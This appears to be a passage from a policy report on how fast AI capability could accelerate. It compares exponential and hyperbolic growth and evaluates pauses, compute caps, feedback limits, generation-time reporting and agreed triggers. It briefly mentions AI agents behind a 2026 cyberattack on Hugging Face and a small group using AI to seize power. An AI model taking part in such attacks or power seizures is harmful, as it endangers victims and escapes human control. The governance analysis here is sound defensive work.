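A gradual path is attractive mainly because people can learn from small failures before larger ones become possible. If a laboratory releases a major model every six months and capability doubles every year, it releases about 13 models between the warning and the danger, each about 40 percent more capable than the last. On the exponential that is ten times as fast, it releases one or two, each 32 times as capable as the last. With p = 2, it may not release any. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by AI of intermediate power.

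He also expects faster progress to widen the gap between the leading AI and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. On an exponential, a three-month lead always gives the same capability ratio, 1.2 if capability doubles yearly and 5.7 if it grows ten times as fast. With p = 2, the ratio grows from 2.7 when the leader reaches the warning level to 174 when it reaches the danger level. By then the rival has not reached the warning level, so it has had no experience of its own with AI at that level.

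Gradual growth can still be too fast for human institutions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 happening in a single decade. In that decade, the Manhattan Project starts three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum during the Cuban missile crisis. Because human thinking doesn't speed up when technology does, they compare the scenario to living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

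They think AI could bring about such a decade even without a software loop. They estimate that research effort would have to grow 600-fold over the ten years. In their conservative scenario, AI matches human researchers just as training runs stop growing, but its research effort still grows fivefold a year, an ordinary exponential with a doubling time of about five months. Over a decade, that is a ten-million-fold increase, enough for more than three hundred years of technological progress at the recent rate.

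MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment, and their scenario still easily exceeds it. But this allowance is a guess, and if some essential steps still depended on people or on experiments that can't be sped up, as in Clancy's account of automation, most of the extra effort would be wasted. The scenario shows that steady exponential growth could produce extreme change, but the outcome depends on how well AI labour can replace the other things research needs.

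Axios quotes Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas saying that democracies, economies and legal systems "weren't built to absorb AI at the rate it's advancing". It also points out that even a rapid explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life, because companies must reorganise and workers must decide when to trust the systems. That delay would help people adapt to changes in their jobs, but it would help much less against cyberattacks, because they don't require the victims to adopt AI.

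A gradual path can also bring large effects sooner. Take two curves of capability that start at 1 today and both reach 1,000 in ten years. The exponential passes 10 after 3.3 years, but a hyperbola with p = 2 takes nine years to pass 10 and then grows a hundredfold in the last year. People have far longer to learn under the exponential, but they also spend far longer living with AI that can do serious harm.

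### Can AI speed up the defence?

If AI speeds up the creation of dangers, it may speed up protection against them too. There was some evidence of this in 2026. Hugging Face used an openly available model from China to help end the July attack, and during the September pause OpenAI had teams of its own agents look for flaws in its defences, then fixed those flaws before resuming training.

The amount of defensive work AI could do before the danger arrives depends on the growth curve. If a fixed share of all AI labour goes to defence, and the amount of labour is proportional to capability, then defenders whose AI doubles in capability every year get about 1,430 times as much AI labour during the response window as they would get in a year at today's level. The multiple falls to 143 on the exponential that is ten times as fast, and to only 6.6 with p = 2, where about half of the labour arrives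 in the last five days. More capable AI might be worth more than its share of labour suggests, but AI labour can't make up for a short window if most of it arrives near the end.

Better AI is also useful only if people have it in time and listen to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that civil servants who work on sensitive matters in the United States or Britain often can't use the best models available to the public. They recommend fixing this now, and think getting AI to help with a problem even a few months earlier could be enormously useful. Some problems will still arrive before the AI that could help with them. For example, a small group might use AI to seize power before anyone has AI good enough to help prevent it. Treaties, appointments and training also take years, however good the advice is.

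Ord is more pessimistic. He expects self-improving AI to speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to understand what is happening.

### Changing the pace

Some proposed responses slow progress at every level of capability, which lowers the constant k in the growth equation or stops growth for a time. Others weaken the link between better AI and faster research, which lowers the exponent p. The table compares several simple versions of these responses, assuming that each takes effect as soon as the warning comes and that everyone complies.

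| Measure | Window on the exponential | Window with p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 years | 52 days |
| Progress at half the pace | 13.3 years | 104 days |
| One pause of a year | 7.6 years | 1.1 years |
| A six-month pause at each doubling | 9.6 years | 3.1 years |
| No further rise in the growth rate | 6.6 years | 8 months |
| Growth of at most 10 percent a month | 6.6 years | 4 years |

Halving the pace gains more than six years on the exponential curve but only 52 days on the hyperbolic curve with p = 2. A one-year pause gains a year on either curve. The difference between slowing and pausing matters for proposals such as the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" and for the "extra year or two" that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes to gain. Amodei's September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" calls for outside evaluators inside laboratories, industry coordination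 on pace, and global cooperation.

If capability doubles every year, developers could gain Amodei's first extra year by working about 13 percent more slowly between the warning and the danger. With p = 2, they would have to slow to an eighth of their normal pace. A complete stop would be easier to define, and perhaps easier to check, but it would not weaken the feedback. With p = 2, the danger would still arrive 52 days after work resumed at its normal pace. The extra time would be valuable only if people used it to improve protection or change how research resumed.

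A single company's pause does little to slow the whole field. OpenAI said on 7 August that it was slowing work on Astra, its next major model, because of what the model might do in cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may be the first time a leading laboratory has committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew the promise in February 2026. A laboratory three months ahead of a rival can pause for three months before the rival catches up. If the rival keeps going, the pause delays the danger by three months.

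MacAskill and Moorhouse see two ways around this problem. One is international agreement, because strict rules may otherwise help the countries that ignore them. The other is for a country or group of countries to build a long lead and use it to slow down during the most dangerous period. Rivals might accept that lead in return for a promised share of the benefits, since a guaranteed fifth of an enormous gain is better than a one-in-five chance of all of it. But rivals would have to trust the leader to keep its promise once it no longer needed them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this would be very hard to achieve.

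They also suggest improving algorithms sooner, so that less room for improvement remains when AI takes over the research. That would spread an explosion over a longer period, but only if there is a ceiling on improvement. In the plain growth equation, which has no ceiling, a jump in capability today makes the warning come earlier but doesn't lengthen the window. Anyone who thinks the ceiling is far away would therefore have little reason to favor this approach.

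Limits on computing power can slow AI progress more effectively than other measures if dangerous AI needs many more chips than today's. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and the supply grows by about 28 percent a year. If the supply when AGI arrives is eight times what AGI needs, a chip shortage never delays his weak-amplification case, in which getting from AGI to superintelligence takes almost twelve years. His formulas imply that the same supply would lengthen the rapid transition from under six months to about ten years. The factor of 100 is an assumption, and better algorithms might reduce it a great deal.

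Compute limits also weaken feedback, because a company that can't buy more chips can't turn its earnings into more experiments. The investment loop then stops, even if the software loop continues.

### Changing the feedback

Laboratories could weaken the feedback directly by limiting how much of their research AI does. Ord lists several options for restricting AI that improves itself, including careful monitoring, meaningful human control, limits on how much capability may rise in a month, mandatory pauses at set levels, and bans on certain methods. He does not work out their details.

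Such limits lengthen the window far more if they come early. If p falls from 2 to 1 when capability reaches 10, the growth rate stays at the level it has already reached, and the window is eight months. If p falls when capability is 2, the window is 3.3 years. If negotiators agree on the change only 46 days after the warning, which is how long OpenAI's full report took, the window is 63 days instead of 52. On a steep curve, a feedback limit will therefore add very little time if people start negotiating it only when they see the acceleration.

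A minimum cycle time would require a set wait before each generation of AI is used to build the next. This would rule out a finite-time singularity and, in Burtsev's model, cap how fast gains amplify. But it wouldn't guarantee much time to respond, because each generation could be a bigger jump than the last. In the stepwise equation with f(A) = A² and one-year cycles, capability goes from 10 to 110 in one cycle and passes 12,000 in the next. Longer cycles with larger jumps would also make it harder to learn from early failures. A minimum cycle time would therefore need to be combined with a limit on how much capability can grow in each cycle.

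A monthly limit on growth would slow progress under either model. If capability grows by at most 10 percent a month, it takes at least four years to get from 10 to 1,000, whatever the value of p. But a regulator couldn't detect a breach of a 10 percent limit with either the ECI or METR's time horizon. A limit on inputs, such as the amount of computing power that AI agents use for research, would be easier to check but less closely tied to capability.

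Limits on feedback would be harder to enforce than a pause in large training runs. A rule would have to draw a line between an engineer asking a model to correct some code and an agent running experiments for a week without supervision, since both involve using AI for AI research. A laboratory can also do much of this work on chips it uses for other purposes. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless think political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow the deployment of automated research, even if the technical conditions for an acceleration are met.

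### Acting before the shape is known

Measures are most attractive if they help on a steep curve and impose little burden on a gradual one. A good example is Ord's proposal that leading laboratories report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. If pretraining cycles fell from six months to three and then to six weeks, regulators would have a reason to worry even if the latest benchmark scores looked ordinary. If the cycles stayed at six months, any acceleration would have to come from larger gains in each cycle.

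The reports would show how much time people have between one generation and the next, which is useful whatever curve progress follows, though they couldn't settle whether a singularity lies ahead. Laboratories would need a common definition, because otherwise a company could count only its slowest loop. Laboratories that feared helping competitors could report in confidence to a government, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest for other measures of research automation.

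Prompt reporting of incidents also helps whether AI progress is hyperbolic or exponential. In July 2026, Hugging Face dealt with an attack for days before it learned whose agents were responsible. A rule could require laboratories to contact likely victims within a day or two.

Agreeing on a trigger in advance would save time that people would otherwise spend arguing about whether a warning is real. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that no single advance will seem large enough to justify action. They suggest deciding beforehand what would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI having automated half of machine learning researchers' labour. Anthropic's own figure for work that AI did with only high-level supervision was 26 percent in August 2026, so a trigger of that kind would have to be agreed soon to be useful. It would gain time only if it came with a response, such as an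 outside review before the next training run.

If growth proves gradual, most of this preparation will have used staff time, given up some confidentiality and led to a few unnecessary reviews. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to home insurance, which has to be bought before a fire. Conditional limits can also impose little burden if regulators set them above the ordinary pace of progress. A limit of 10 percent a month wouldn't affect a quantity that doubles every year, but it would hold back one that doubles every four months, which grows by 19 percent a month. A limit of 25 percent would affect neither and still guarantee about 21 months between the warning and the danger.

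A long pause would also protect against accelerating growth, but it has greater drawbacks. It delays medical and economic benefits by the length of the pause, whether or not growth would have accelerated, and may also help less careful developers catch up. The possibility of hyperbolic growth is not enough to justify a long pause today, because an early, conditional measure gains a similar amount of time on most of the curves considered here. Evidence that a particular model is already dangerous could justify one whichever curve growth follows, as OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 illustrate.

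Institutions built for a crisis also create risks. Some people favor a single AI project because it would reduce the pressure to cut corners, but MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that this could concentrate power among very few people. If growth proved gradual, those institutions might outlast the emergency that justified them, so powers granted in advance should expire unless legislators renew them.
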